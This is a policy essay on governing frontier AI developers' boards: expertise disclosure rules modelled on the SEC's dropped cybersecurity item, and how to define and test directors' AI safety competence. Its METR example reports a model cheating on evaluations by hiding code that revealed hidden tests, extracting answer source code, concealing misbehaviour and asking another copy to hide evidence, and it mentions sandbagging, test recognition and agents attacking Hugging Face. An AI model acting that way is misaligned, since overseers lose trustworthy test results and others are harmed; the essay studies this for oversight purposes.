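The company's record did not improve immediately. In September 2020 a tree fell on a PG&E line and started the Zogg Fire, which killed four people. The state issued PG&E a safety certificate in January 2021. Three months later, the California Public Utilities Commission placed the company under enhanced oversight because it had not prioritized its riskiest lines when clearing trees. That July another tree on a PG&E line started the Dixie Fire, which burned more than 960,000 acres. PG&E received its next certificate in January 2022. In March 2022 the California State Auditor reported that the state had approved utilities' fire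 prevention plans despite serious deficiencies.

The fires started within about a year of the new directors' arrival, on a network that previous managers had neglected for decades, so it would be unfair to judge the directors by them. PG&E caused no comparable disaster in 2023 or 2024. The company attributes much of this to settings that cut the power within a fraction of a second when something touches a line, and nobody can separate the safety committee's contribution from that of the engineers or the weather.

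The certificate deserves more criticism because the state agency that reviewed the committee every year, as an AI vetting body might, could easily verify the committee's composition but not the condition of thousands of miles of power line. If a state offered AI developers protection from liability for having a qualified safety committee, it should also make that protection depend on outside tests of the models. Otherwise a company could gain a large legal benefit by making two or three appointments.

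### Two definitions of an AI safety expert

Suppose a law required every frontier AI developer to have at least one AI safety expert on the board committee that oversees safety. A narrow draft might define the expert as someone who has personally designed, run or reviewed safety tests of advanced AI models, or published research on making them safe, within the past five years. A broad draft might accept experience in AI, cybersecurity or managing serious risks at a large organisation, or in supervising people who do this work.

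| Kind of director | Examples | Narrow draft | Broad draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety researcher | Zico Kolter, Paul Christiano | Pass | Pass |
| AI developer's own executive | Dario Amodei | Probably pass | Pass |
| Software executive | Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo | Fail | Pass |
| Security official | Paul Nakasone | Fail | Pass |
| Head of a company with hazardous products | Vas Narasimhan | Fail | Pass |
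| Former finance chief | Chris Liddell | Fail | Probably pass |
| Consumer internet executive | Reed Hastings | Fail | Probably pass |
| Venture investor | Yasmin Razavi | Fail | Doubtful |

Under the broad draft, OpenAI and Anthropic would comply without changing anything. If the drafter added the SEC's "other relevant experience", Razavi could probably qualify too. The wording about supervision weakens the requirement most, because almost anyone who has run a technology company has employed people who work on AI or security.

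OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would meet the narrow draft's requirement with Kolter and Christiano. Anthropic's safety and risk committee would not, so the company would have to recruit a qualified director. Dario Amodei could not fill the seat if the law also required the expert to be independent, as it should. A drawback of the narrow draft is that it would favour people who have recently worked for a competitor.

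A better draft would copy the part of the SEC's definition that the evidence supports. It would accept people who have built, run, audited or evaluated safety tests of AI models, including government testers and outside evaluators, even if those models were not the most advanced. Supervisors would qualify only if they had taken part in the technical judgments, and the law would state that being a chief executive is not enough. Most directors who fail the narrow draft's test would fail this one too, but the company would have more people to choose from.

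The draft should also avoid listing kinds of experience as alternatives, as Boeing's wording does with "or". A safety committee also benefits from experience with medicines, like Narasimhan's, and with security, like Nakasone's. If the law is meant to secure these kinds of experience, it should reserve separate seats for them, because a company that can choose between AI safety, security and general risk management will tend to choose whichever it already has.

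## The SEC's dropped rule on disclosing directors' cybersecurity expertise

A rule can require a company to tell investors which of its directors, if any, have expertise in a subject, instead of requiring it to reserve a board seat for an expert. The SEC proposed such a disclosure requirement for cybersecurity in March 2022 and dropped it 16 months later. Anyone proposing a similar requirement for AI developers will have to address the SEC's reasons for dropping the cybersecurity one.

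### What the SEC proposed

The 2022 proposal mainly covered how listed companies report cyberattacks and manage the risk of attacks. Companies disclosed 28 breaches in 2011 and 144 in 2019, and the SEC was concerned that others went unreported (SEC, 2022). The proposal also included Item 407(j), which would have required companies to name any director with cybersecurity expertise and fully describe that expertise. The description would have appeared in the annual report and in the proxy statement, which stockholders receive before they vote on directors.

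The SEC did not define expertise. It listed three kinds of evidence for a company to consider:

- Work experience, for example as an information security officer, security auditor, security engineer or business continuity planner.
- A degree or certification in cybersecurity.
- "Knowledge, skills, or other background" in areas such as risk management, security assessment or incident handling.

The third kind is about as loose as the "other relevant experience" in the audit committee rule. The list also had no time limit, so a director who ran a security team in the 1990s could have qualified. But the company would have had to describe the expertise, so a sceptical investor could have discounted a vague description.

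Item 407(j) would not have required a company to disclose that its board had no cybersecurity expert. The audit committee rule requires companies to disclose the lack of a financial expert, and the SEC asked the public whether Item 407(j) should do the same for cybersecurity.

The proposal would also have given the directors companies named a safe harbor like the one for financial experts. The safe harbor would have covered claims under Section 11 of the Securities Act, which lets investors sue over false statements in a prospectus.

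The commissioners approved the proposal by three votes to one (Tonkovic, 2022, *SEC proposes to mandate cybersecurity disclosures by public companies*). Hester Peirce, who dissented, thought it read like a list of expectations about how companies should run their cybersecurity programmes.

### Who supported it and who objected

The SEC received more than 150 comment letters. Most were about reporting attacks, according to Inside Cybersecurity, but Item 407(j) also drew a lot of comment.

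Supporters of the proposed rule included large investors such as CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. The Council of Institutional Investors said investors needed the information to cast informed votes on directors. Principles for Responsible Investment, a UN-backed investor network, called board expertise a useful starting point for assessing a company's approach to cybersecurity.

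The SEC also counted the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) as a supporter, though one might have expected directors to resist. In its letter, NACD stressed that boards and managers have distinct roles, and that managers, not boards, have the power to control the risk.

Some supporters had a commercial interest in the proposal. The SANS Institute trains security professionals, and ISC2 certifies them. ISC2 wanted only certified people to count as experts and suggested which industry certificates should qualify. An AI version of the rule would probably attract similar requests from organizations offering AI safety courses at the time.

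The opponents were more numerous, and their main objections were these:

- The American Bar Association argued that a company's risks keep changing, so directors need broad skills in overseeing risk and management more than expertise in one kind of risk.
- The New York Stock Exchange, the US Chamber of Commerce and others predicted that disclosure would push companies to recruit cybersecurity experts, and said there were too few to go round. BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade body, expected small companies to have the most trouble.
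- The Chamber added that the cost of degrees and certificates could keep people from underrepresented groups out of these posts.
- The law firm Wilson Sonsini warned that companies might spend money on an expert director at the expense of their actual defences.
- BIO, Chevron and others feared that hackers or foreign governments would target the directors whom companies named.

The prediction that Item 407(j) would become a de facto mandate was reasonable, because large companies had quickly named financial experts under the audit committee rule. Item 407(j) would have put less pressure on companies than that rule did, since a company without an expert could have said nothing, but investors would have noticed which companies reported no expert.

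The argument for broad skills was the most serious objection because it would hold even if experts were plentiful. A board has perhaps ten seats, so if regulators asked for a specialist in cybersecurity, then one in climate and another in AI, a company could end up with directors who each understood only part of the board's work. The release also lists the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee among those making this kind of argument, so investors' representatives did not all support the item.

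Several commenters suggested that a company could instead show its board's competence by identifying the outside experts the board relied on, listing the directors' training or disclosing how often the board met with the chief information security officer.

### Why the SEC dropped it

The SEC adopted the final rules on 26 July 2023 by three votes to two, as Foley (2023) reports, without Item 407(j). In its explanation, the SEC gave four reasons:

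- Managers design and run most of a company's cybersecurity processes.
- Directors with broad skills in risk management and strategy often oversee that work effectively without being specialists, "as they do with other sophisticated technical matters".
- Information about directors' expertise may not be material for every company, meaning important to a reasonable investor.
- Investors can make sound decisions using the other disclosures in the rules, and a company that considers board expertise necessary would probably mention it there.

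The SEC did not cite the shortage of experts as a reason for dropping the rule. It also gave no evidence for its second reason, which is plausible but needed evidence the most.

The rules kept a disclosure about oversight, Item 106(c), which requires a company to describe in its annual report how its board oversees cybersecurity risk, name any committee responsible and explain how the directors learn about the risk. The company also has to describe management's role, and the SEC tells it to consider including the responsible managers' expertise in enough detail "to fully describe the nature of the expertise". The dropped proposal used almost the same words for directors' expertise.

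The SEC dropped two proposed requirements from its final rules: that companies disclose their directors' cybersecurity expertise, under Item 407(j), and that they disclose how often their boards discuss cybersecurity. Some opponents of Item 407(j) had suggested a measure similar to the second, the frequency of meetings with the security chief, as a better sign of competence.

The fourth reason depends on companies volunteering the information. *SEC Declines to Require Identification of Cybersecurity Expertise on Board*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, reports that only a third of the top 25 companies highlighted a director's cybersecurity expertise in their proxy statements, and only a handful of those explained how the director had acquired it. Many of the others may have had no such director, but investors can't tell which ones. Item 407(j) could have solved this problem if it had also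 required companies to say when they had no director with cybersecurity expertise.

### Climate expertise and New York's cybersecurity rule

The SEC did much the same with climate change. In March 2022 it proposed requiring companies to disclose whether any director had expertise in climate-related risks and to describe that expertise. When it adopted its climate rules in March 2024, it dropped this requirement but kept one on the expertise of the managers responsible for those risks. The SEC suspended the rules a month later because of lawsuits, and in 2025 it stopped defending them in court.

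Twice within a year, the SEC decided that companies should disclose managers' expertise but not directors'. A third proposal, covering directors' AI expertise, would therefore start at a disadvantage. However, the first two were written for thousands of companies, including many for which the subject was minor.

New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks, insurers and other financial companies in the state, imposed a duty on boards rather than a disclosure requirement. Since November 2024, its cybersecurity regulation has required a company's board, or an equivalent body, to have "sufficient understanding of cybersecurity-related matters" to oversee cybersecurity risk. The board may use advisers to meet this standard. It must also regularly review management's reports and confirm that the cybersecurity programme has enough resources.

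An earlier draft of New York's rule required boards to have "sufficient expertise and knowledge", or advisers who did. Before adopting the rule, the department replaced "expertise and knowledge" with "understanding", which is easier to apply to a board of generalists.

| Provision | Whose knowledge | What the company has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed Item 407(j) | Any director with cybersecurity expertise | Name the director and describe the expertise | Dropped in July 2023 |
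| Proposed climate item | Any director with climate expertise | Say whether there is one and describe the expertise | Dropped in March 2024 |
| SEC's Item 106(c) | Managers responsible for cybersecurity | Describe their role, with their expertise among the details to consider | In force |
| New York's rule | The board as a whole | Have a sufficient understanding, with advisers if necessary | In force |

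New York's standard is closer to what an overseer of AI developers should want, because a company can't comply just by publishing a biography. But it is vague, and a board that relies heavily on advisers could claim to meet it while understanding very little. If the rule works, it is because the department can examine and fine companies. A company's chief executive and security chief must also certify each year that it complies or acknowledge that it does not.

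The same department houses the office that will oversee frontier developers under New York's AI law, so it already has wording it could propose for their boards, though that law may not give it the power to do so.

### Do the SEC's reasons apply to AI developers?

The third reason, materiality, is the easiest to answer. A restaurant chain has to protect its customers' card numbers, but its value to investors depends mostly on its restaurants. At a frontier AI developer, model safety affects what the company can sell, what it may be liable for and whether governments let it continue. newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report on Anthropic's prospectus, says the document warns of catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. Mowshowitz complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Even so, a company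 that gives investors such a warning can hardly argue that its directors' ability to oversee the risk is immaterial.

The reason is weaker for Alphabet or Meta, where AI models are one part of a large business, but model safety still doesn't seem minor for either.

The first reason, about management, applies in part to AI developers. Their staff design and run the safety tests, just as staff at other companies run the firewalls. But directors rarely have to approve a change to a firewall, whereas OpenAI's SSC can halt a model release. The division between managers who do the technical work and directors who oversee it doesn't hold when such a committee has to decide whether to halt a release.

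The SEC's claim that generalists can oversee technical matters is harder to assess. A director who knows little about cybersecurity can ask whether the company follows the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's cybersecurity framework, and can hire one of many firms to check. The director can also get some idea of what goes wrong from other companies' breaches. AI safety has outside evaluators, but their methods are much newer and they often disagree about what a good result proves. A generalist can ask whether a model passed a safety test, but may not notice that the test was too easy. The SEC's claim would become more convincing for AI as the tests mature, so a disclosure rule could reasonably expire or come up for review after a few years.

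The fourth reason barely applies to AI developers. The SEC could drop Item 407(j) knowing that Item 106 would remain, but there is no equivalent item on model safety. Item 106 covers threats to a company's information systems, such as the theft of a model. It might also cover a model that broke out of a test environment and into the company's other systems, since the SEC generally treats accidental events as unauthorised. It would not cover a model that helped a customer make a weapon. An AI disclosure should therefore cover both who is on the board and how the board oversees model safety.

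The objections that the SEC did not adopt also apply differently to frontier AI developers. There are fewer independent experts in AI safety than in cybersecurity, but only a handful of companies would recruit them. The concern that boards would fill up with single-subject specialists is less persuasive when the subject is the company's main product. Hackers might well target a director known to understand a developer's models, but the members of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety committees are already publicly named.

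### A disclosure item for AI developers

An item for AI developers could borrow the structure of Item 407(j) and require the admission that the SEC left out. It might read:

1. Name each director with expertise in testing advanced AI models or making them safe. Do the same for members of any other body that can stop a release or elect directors. Describe the work on which the claim rests and when the person last did it.
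2. If nobody on the committee responsible for model safety has this expertise, say so and explain why.
3. Describe how the committee learns about test results. Identify any outside experts who advise it and say whether they report to it directly or through management.
4. Naming a person under this item does not add to that person's duties or liability, or reduce anyone else's.

The item needs the words "any other body" to cover the SSC, which belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, and Anthropic's trustees, who are not directors. The third paragraph adopts the opponents' suggestion about outside experts, so that a company without an expert director has something useful to report. The SEC could copy California's thresholds for computing power and revenue to decide which companies the item covers. The item could apply to OpenAI only once the company sold shares to the public.

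Anthropic's prospectus gives some of this information. Its cover describes the LTBT as a body intended to have expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise", but does not identify which of the four or five trustees has expertise in each field. SEC rules also require a prospectus to give each director's recent career and the qualifications that led the company to choose that person. The rules do not require it to state whether anyone on the safety and risk committee can judge a model's test results. Item 106 does not apply to a prospectus, so Anthropic will not have to describe its board's oversight of cybersecurity until it files an annual report.

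Under the second paragraph of the draft, Anthropic would probably have to state that neither member of that committee, Vas Narasimhan or Chris Liddell, has expertise in AI safety. It could then explain that it wanted people used to managing serious risks, and point to the medicines Narasimhan has brought through approval. Some investors would find that convincing. The explanation would take the company very little time or money to write, and would give critics a specific claim to dispute.

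The Council of Institutional Investors supported Item 407(j) because it would help investors vote, but the trust and the founders control board elections at Anthropic, and Mark Zuckerberg controls them at Meta. Public investors in these companies could sell their shares or complain, but they could not replace a director they considered unqualified. A disclosure requirement would still be worth having because it would cost little, but where founders or trustees choose the board, it would have to work mainly through embarrassment.

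## Defining and testing AI safety competence in a director

A law that reserves a board seat for an expert in AI safety, or requires a company to disclose whether its board has one, must define AI safety expertise. People use the term for at least three abilities: doing research on how to make AI models safe, managing the risks of a hazardous technology, and questioning what managers report. Many people are good at one of these and poor at the others.

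### Research, risk management and questioning

Directors need research skill most when they have to judge whether a test is good enough, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) may have to before halting a release. It is much less useful for deciding how much risk to accept or whether the safety team has enough staff.

Experience in risk management helps a director oversee AI safety. A person who has run drug trials or an airline's safety department is used to setting a limit before the results arrive and keeping to it even when a delay is expensive. However, AI models can fail in ways that other products can't. For example, a model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently, which a medicine in a trial can't do.

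For any decision, directors need to ask managers what their claims depend on, notice when an answer avoids the question, and withhold their vote until they get a better answer. Lawyers and auditors question claims this way in their work, but without some knowledge of AI they may not notice when a confident answer is unsound.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) described the SSC's role as overseeing risk management at OpenAI and said he hoped to help by providing expertise. Even a leading safety researcher will therefore probably spend most of his committee time judging other people's work.

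For a director who votes on releases, a reasonable definition of AI safety competence is the ability to read a safety team's results and recommendation, find the assumptions the recommendation depends on, and decide what the company should do if one of them is wrong. This mostly means asking questions, with enough technical knowledge to judge the answers and enough experience with risk to act before the answers are complete. Directors do not need to be able to design better tests, because staff and outside evaluators can do that.

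### What a director would need to know

Capability evaluations measure the best a model can do. Testers give it tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, and count its successes. The result will be too low if they give the model poor tools or too little time, or if it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. It will be too high if the answers were in the model's training data.

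Alignment evaluations measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice, for example whether it lies to a user or gets around a restriction to finish a job. Their best-known weakness is that the model may recognise the test. If a new model misbehaves less often in these tests than the last one, it may be safer or just better at recognising them.

A director also needs to know how the company protects its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes measures that stop a model from being stolen or escaping from measures that stop customers from misusing it, such as filters on prompts and responses. These protections can weaken even when the model stays the same, because attackers find new methods. A director should therefore ask when testers last tried to bypass the protections and how skilled those testers were.

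The risk thresholds in a company's safety framework are supposed to be "if-then" rules that tie each capability level to specific protections. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the written frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Most also used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. A director has to know which decisions the company's framework leaves open, since managers are most likely to bring those to the board.

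Finally, a director should know who can shut a model down when something goes wrong, how long that takes and whom the company must tell. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Recognising that an odd test result is an incident takes more understanding than learning these deadlines.

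### One model with three estimates

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is best known for the 50% time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026, METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test consisted of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

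METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with these attempts:

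| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have solved the task honestly |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining tasks are representative |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Exploiting the test shows as much skill as solving the task |

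Suppose that managers recommend a release and their summary for the board says only that the model's time horizon is 11.3 hours. This is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released months earlier, so it looks unremarkable. A competent director would ask several questions:

- What does 11.3 hours mean? It is not how long the model can keep working, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. It refers to human working time, and the model fails half of its attempts at tasks of that length. A model that fails half the time can still be dangerous if an attacker can simply try again.
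- How did METR score the cheating? Some of the attempts it counted as failures may have been on tasks the model could have solved honestly, so 11.3 hours may be too low. Finding an exploit is also a skill, and a worrying one if the board is concerned about cyberattacks.
- How certain is the figure? Even the usual method allows for 40 hours. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, and the top of the interval rose to more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.
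- What else supports the recommendation? METR concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had given it. The director should ask to see those scores, because an apparently independent conclusion rests partly on the company's own figures.
- Who approved the report? METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR said that it had not changed its conclusions because of this review, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

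A director who knows only the headline figure would also miss what the cheating suggests about the model's behaviour. METR noted that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour, and that OpenAI had reported attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and disclosed these incidents, but said it might worry more about a future model with fewer visible problems, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. The director should therefore ask how the company would interpret a drop in cheating by the next model.

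This question became more pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) cites the attack as a prominent example of models prioritizing a good test score over their designers' wishes. Nobody knows whether a better-informed board would have prevented the attack, but METR had publicly warned of the same tendency a few weeks earlier.

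Directors can also ask for evidence that the public never sees. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic's directors could ask to read the full version, but they would need some skill to use it. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it.

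### Ways to check competence

Most of the methods available to a vetting body already exist in some form:

| Method | Example | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | European Central Bank's thresholds for bank directors | Exposure to the work | Whether the person did it well |
| Publications | OpenAI's choice of Zico Kolter for his research | Research skill in a particular area | Judgment about risk; work that companies keep secret |
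| Written examination | India's test for independent directors | Knowledge of a fixed syllabus | Ability to use it on an unfamiliar problem |
| Interview | UK regulator's approval of Paul Flowers | How a candidate explains and responds | Conduct once on the board |
| Training duty | EU rules on cybersecurity and technology risk | Mainly attendance | Whether the director learned enough |
| Certificate | Courses and examinations in AI governance | General knowledge of law and risk management | How frontier models and their tests fail |

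#### India's test

India requires aspiring independent directors to join an official databank and, unless they are exempt, to pass an online test. When the government announced the test in 2019, candidates had one year to pass, and people with ten years' experience as a director or senior manager were exempt, according to BloombergQuint's *Government To Introduce Online Proficiency Test For Independent Directors*. The pass mark was 60% in the early text of the rule, reproduced by ICAI, India's institute of chartered accountants.

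The government has since made the test easier to pass and easier to avoid. The current rules in the Indian Institute of Corporate Affairs' *Self-Assessment Test* give candidates two years to pass and set a pass mark of 50%. Candidates can take it as often as they like, with a day between attempts. Three years as a director or senior manager of a listed or sufficiently large company is now enough for an exemption. Corporate Professionals' *More relaxations for Independent Directors from online proficiency self-assessment test* (2021) reports that in August 2021 the government also exempted lawyers, accountants and company secretaries with ten years in practice, along with some senior officials.

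The syllabus covers company law, securities law, basic accountancy and corporate governance. The test probably does some good by making first-time directors learn their legal duties, and it requires little of candidates. But a low pass mark and unlimited attempts make it a weak filter, and the exemptions are based on the assumption that people who have already been directors know the law. The test also does not assess whether a candidate understands any particular company's business. An examination for directors of AI developers would probably face pressure for similar exemptions, especially from senior people who dislike being tested.

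#### Training duties in the EU

The EU's 2022 NIS2 directive covers cybersecurity in sectors such as energy, transport and health. Article 20 requires members of a company's management body to take training so they can identify risks and assess the company's security practices. They must also approve and oversee those practices, and can be liable if the company breaks the rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. Article 5 requires members of the management body to maintain enough knowledge to understand and assess technology risk, partly through regular training.

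A director who learned nothing from a training course might still satisfy NIS2, but would satisfy DORA only if they had the required knowledge from elsewhere. DORA's wording would therefore be a better model for AI developers. Neither law sets an examination or a detailed syllabus, so a supervisor would still have to find out what directors know, most easily by asking them about a recent decision.

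#### Certificates in AI governance

The International Association of Privacy Professionals awards its Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional certificate to people who pass a multiple-choice examination. The syllabus covers the foundations of AI governance, the relevant laws and standards, and how to govern the development and use of AI. ISACA, an association of technology auditors, offers an AI audit certificate to people who already hold certain audit qualifications. It covers governance and risk, the operation of AI systems, and audit methods. GARP, the association of risk managers, offers a certificate in AI methods, risks, ethics and model governance.

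These certificates mostly suit people at companies that build or buy ordinary AI systems, such as a bank that uses a model to assess loans. A holder should know what the law requires and how to organise a risk review, but may never have had to decide how to score a model that cheats on a test. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit, runs courses closer to what a frontier developer's director needs, including one on technical AI safety, but it awards its certificates for completing a course.

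A certificate could count as evidence of competence without being required for a board seat. Internal auditors typically hold a professional certificate but do not have to (Schuett, 2023, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*). Schuett also warns that the benefits of internal audit depend on whether individuals can identify ineffective practices. An examination on laws and standards would not test that ability well.

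#### A case exercise

A better test would give the candidate a realistic evaluation report and a recommendation from management, with an important weakness to find. The report could resemble METR's on GPT-5.6 Sol, with a summary that gives only the lowest estimate. After an hour of reading, the candidate would question someone playing the head of safety. Examiners would score whether the candidate found the weakness, understood the answers and reached a sensible decision, such as delaying the release until the company had run a particular test.

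A case exercise is much closer to a director's work than a multiple-choice test, much as the simulator is the most realistic part of a nuclear operator's examination. It would also be fair to candidates from different fields, since a pharmaceutical executive could pass without having published on AI. However, examiners would need to know the subject well and write new cases regularly, because candidates would soon learn the old ones. The exercise would also not show whether a director would still ask awkward questions after several years of working with the same chief executive.

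### How quickly the knowledge ages

METR introduced its time horizon in March 2025. By April 2026, Lee (2026) was warning in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete, and in June METR could not get a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer measurements. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report.

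A director who learned about the time horizon measure when it was new would have been out of date within 20 months. Figures for the best models become outdated even faster. Newsroom America describes the time horizon as doubling every four months, so a year-old figure would be too low by a factor of eight. The director would also have missed a new finding that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff did not consider any of the results useful.

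Data from real work also suggests that benchmarks can overstate what models can do. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They completed 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. A director who took METR's 11.3 hours to mean that a model could do half of a researcher's day-long tasks would have been far too optimistic. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, likewise found that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees, although two of them topped the group's index of AI capabilities.

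The questions in the METR example have stayed relevant much longer than the figures. Directors will still need to ask what testers counted as a success, which attempts they discarded and who chose the tasks. A vetting body could therefore test this kind of reasoning when a director joins and perhaps every two or three years after that. Directors also need a briefing on current models at least once a year, and another before any release that relies on a new kind of test.

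Existing schemes would be too slow or check the wrong thing. Germany's government treated training every three years as regular enough when it put NIS2 into national law. India's rules do not mention a retest for people who have passed. The privacy association's certificate lasts two years, but holders renew it mainly by collecting credits for further education. These credits show that holders have spent time on the subject, but not that they can follow a current evaluation.

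### Disagreement over what AI safety includes

Researchers disagree about what belongs in the syllabus. Mother Jones observes that a group of nonprofits mainly concerned with existential risk has nearly monopolised the term "AI safety", and that many of their premises are still contested. Christiano believes there is a meaningful risk that AI progress will accelerate and lead to a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control in the very near term. A syllabus based on his view would spend a lot of time on deceptive models and on AI systems that do AI research.

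Gebru and Bender (2026) argue in *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, an opinion piece for MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, that the recent hacking incidents were security failures and that talk of "runaway" models shifts responsibility from companies to their products. A syllabus based on their argument would concentrate on ordinary security and managers' accountability. Other researchers would want more on discrimination or on chatbots' effects on vulnerable users.

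An examiner could not fairly mark either a fast or a slow forecast of AI progress as wrong, because even people who study the same question can reach different answers. Mother Jones reports that METR estimated AI progress at Anthropic to be very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI, while OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure of its own models. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR's data greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing.

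A syllabus could avoid some of these disputes by starting from the decisions directors make. After an incident like the Hugging Face attack, a board needs to know why the agents attacked and why the company's security allowed it. The company may have to change how it rewards its models if the cause lies in training, and the board may have to replace the people responsible for the security controls if they were careless. A competent director should be able to investigate both explanations, whichever seems more likely at first.

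Examiners could also ask candidates to give the best argument for a view they reject and to name the evidence that would change their minds. This would test candidates' understanding without requiring them to agree with the examiner about when, or whether, a catastrophe is likely. The people who write the syllabus would still have to decide how much of it to devote to loss of control, security and harm to users. That choice will partly reflect which risks they consider most serious, so they should publish their reasons and let critics comment.

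## Whether each director or the board as a whole must be competent

A vetting body that has a test of AI safety competence must also decide how many directors have to pass it. An individual standard requires every director to reach a certain level. A collective standard requires only that the directors cover each subject between them, so a board could include a lawyer who knows nothing about AI models and a researcher who knows nothing about contracts. A demanding individual standard would exclude most current directors of AI developers, while a collective standard can leave a board dependent on one director for its knowledge of a subject.

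### The mixed standard in EU banking

In the EU, each bank director must be competent, and so must the board as a whole. ESMA and EBA (2026) restated both requirements in their draft guidelines on bank directors. Their 2021 guidelines apply until the new ones take effect.

Under the draft, each director needs an up-to-date understanding of the bank's business and risks, appropriate to their responsibilities. This includes subjects a colleague handles, because the directors are jointly accountable for the board's decisions. The board as a whole must also cover every subject the bank's activities require, from accounting to technology. The draft adds the requirements of the EU's AI Act to these subjects.

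The draft also makes it harder for a bank to rely on one knowledgeable person. Enough directors must know each subject "to allow a discussion" of decisions about it. The draft gives no number, but this seems to mean at least two. The bank has to assess its executives and non-executives separately, so a chief executive's knowledge does not make up for a gap among the directors who oversee him. If the same rule applied to Anthropic, Dario Amodei's knowledge of AI would not count towards that of its non-executives.

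An annex lists skills that banks should consider when they assess directors. One is withholding consent to a new product whose risks they cannot gauge because of "a lack of understanding of the architecture, principles or basic assumptions". An AI developer could adopt this almost word for word. A director who could not follow a model's test results would then have a reason to vote against its release, whereas at present it is easier to trust the staff.

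The Belgian central bank's *Collective suitability* calls it best practice for a bank to have at least one executive and one non-executive director with experience in information technology and security.

### How a suitability matrix works

Banks usually check collective competence with a suitability matrix, a table that grades each director on each kind of knowledge the board needs. ESMA and EBA supply a template, which a bank may adapt or replace with its own method. National supervisors publish versions too. DNB's *Management Board suitability matrix*, a form from the Dutch central bank for companies' executive boards, has 31 rows and three grades:

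- Basic means basic knowledge and experience of the subject.
- Advanced means a good understanding that falls short of expertise.
- Expert means enough in-depth knowledge to form an expert judgment independently.

A bank looks for gaps by comparing the knowledge its business requires with the knowledge its directors have. It must record any gap and how it will deal with it. ESMA and EBA suggest training directors, changing the board's procedures, adding a director with the missing competence, or replacing a director. They add that a gap in the board as a whole does not necessarily make any one member unsuitable. The largest banks repeat the comparison at least once a year, and every bank should repeat it after a material change in its business. It would be sensible for an AI developer to repeat it when a model has a dangerous new capability.

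The main weakness of the matrix is that the company fills it in. The Dutch supervisors ask for evidence to limit generous grading, and AFM's *Suitability matrix for members of the supervisory board Group A*, a form from the Dutch markets regulator, requires specific examples to support each grade. But DNB also tells companies that someone who has held various posts in banking for several years should "obviously" get a high score for knowledge of its products. Like the European Central Bank's presumption, this guidance relies on years of service.

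A matrix can help a specialist get onto a board. Guidance from DNB (2017) allowed a candidate with no background in finance to pass if the board lacked the candidate's expertise, the candidate had sufficient financial literacy, and the board as a whole knew enough about finance. The ECB's stricter criteria applied at the most significant banks. In an anonymised case that DNB (2017) published two months later, an insurer nominated an IT expert who had never worked in the sector. He had met the senior managers, attended two board meetings and started a six-month training programme, and his colleagues had more than enough knowledge of insurance. DNB approved him without an interview.

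The Dutch decision looks safer than the British approval of Paul Flowers, because the candidate brought a skill the board needed and would not chair it. An AI developer could appoint a pharmaceutical executive on the same three conditions: the board lacks his experience with hazardous products, he can follow a discussion of model tests, and other directors know the tests well.

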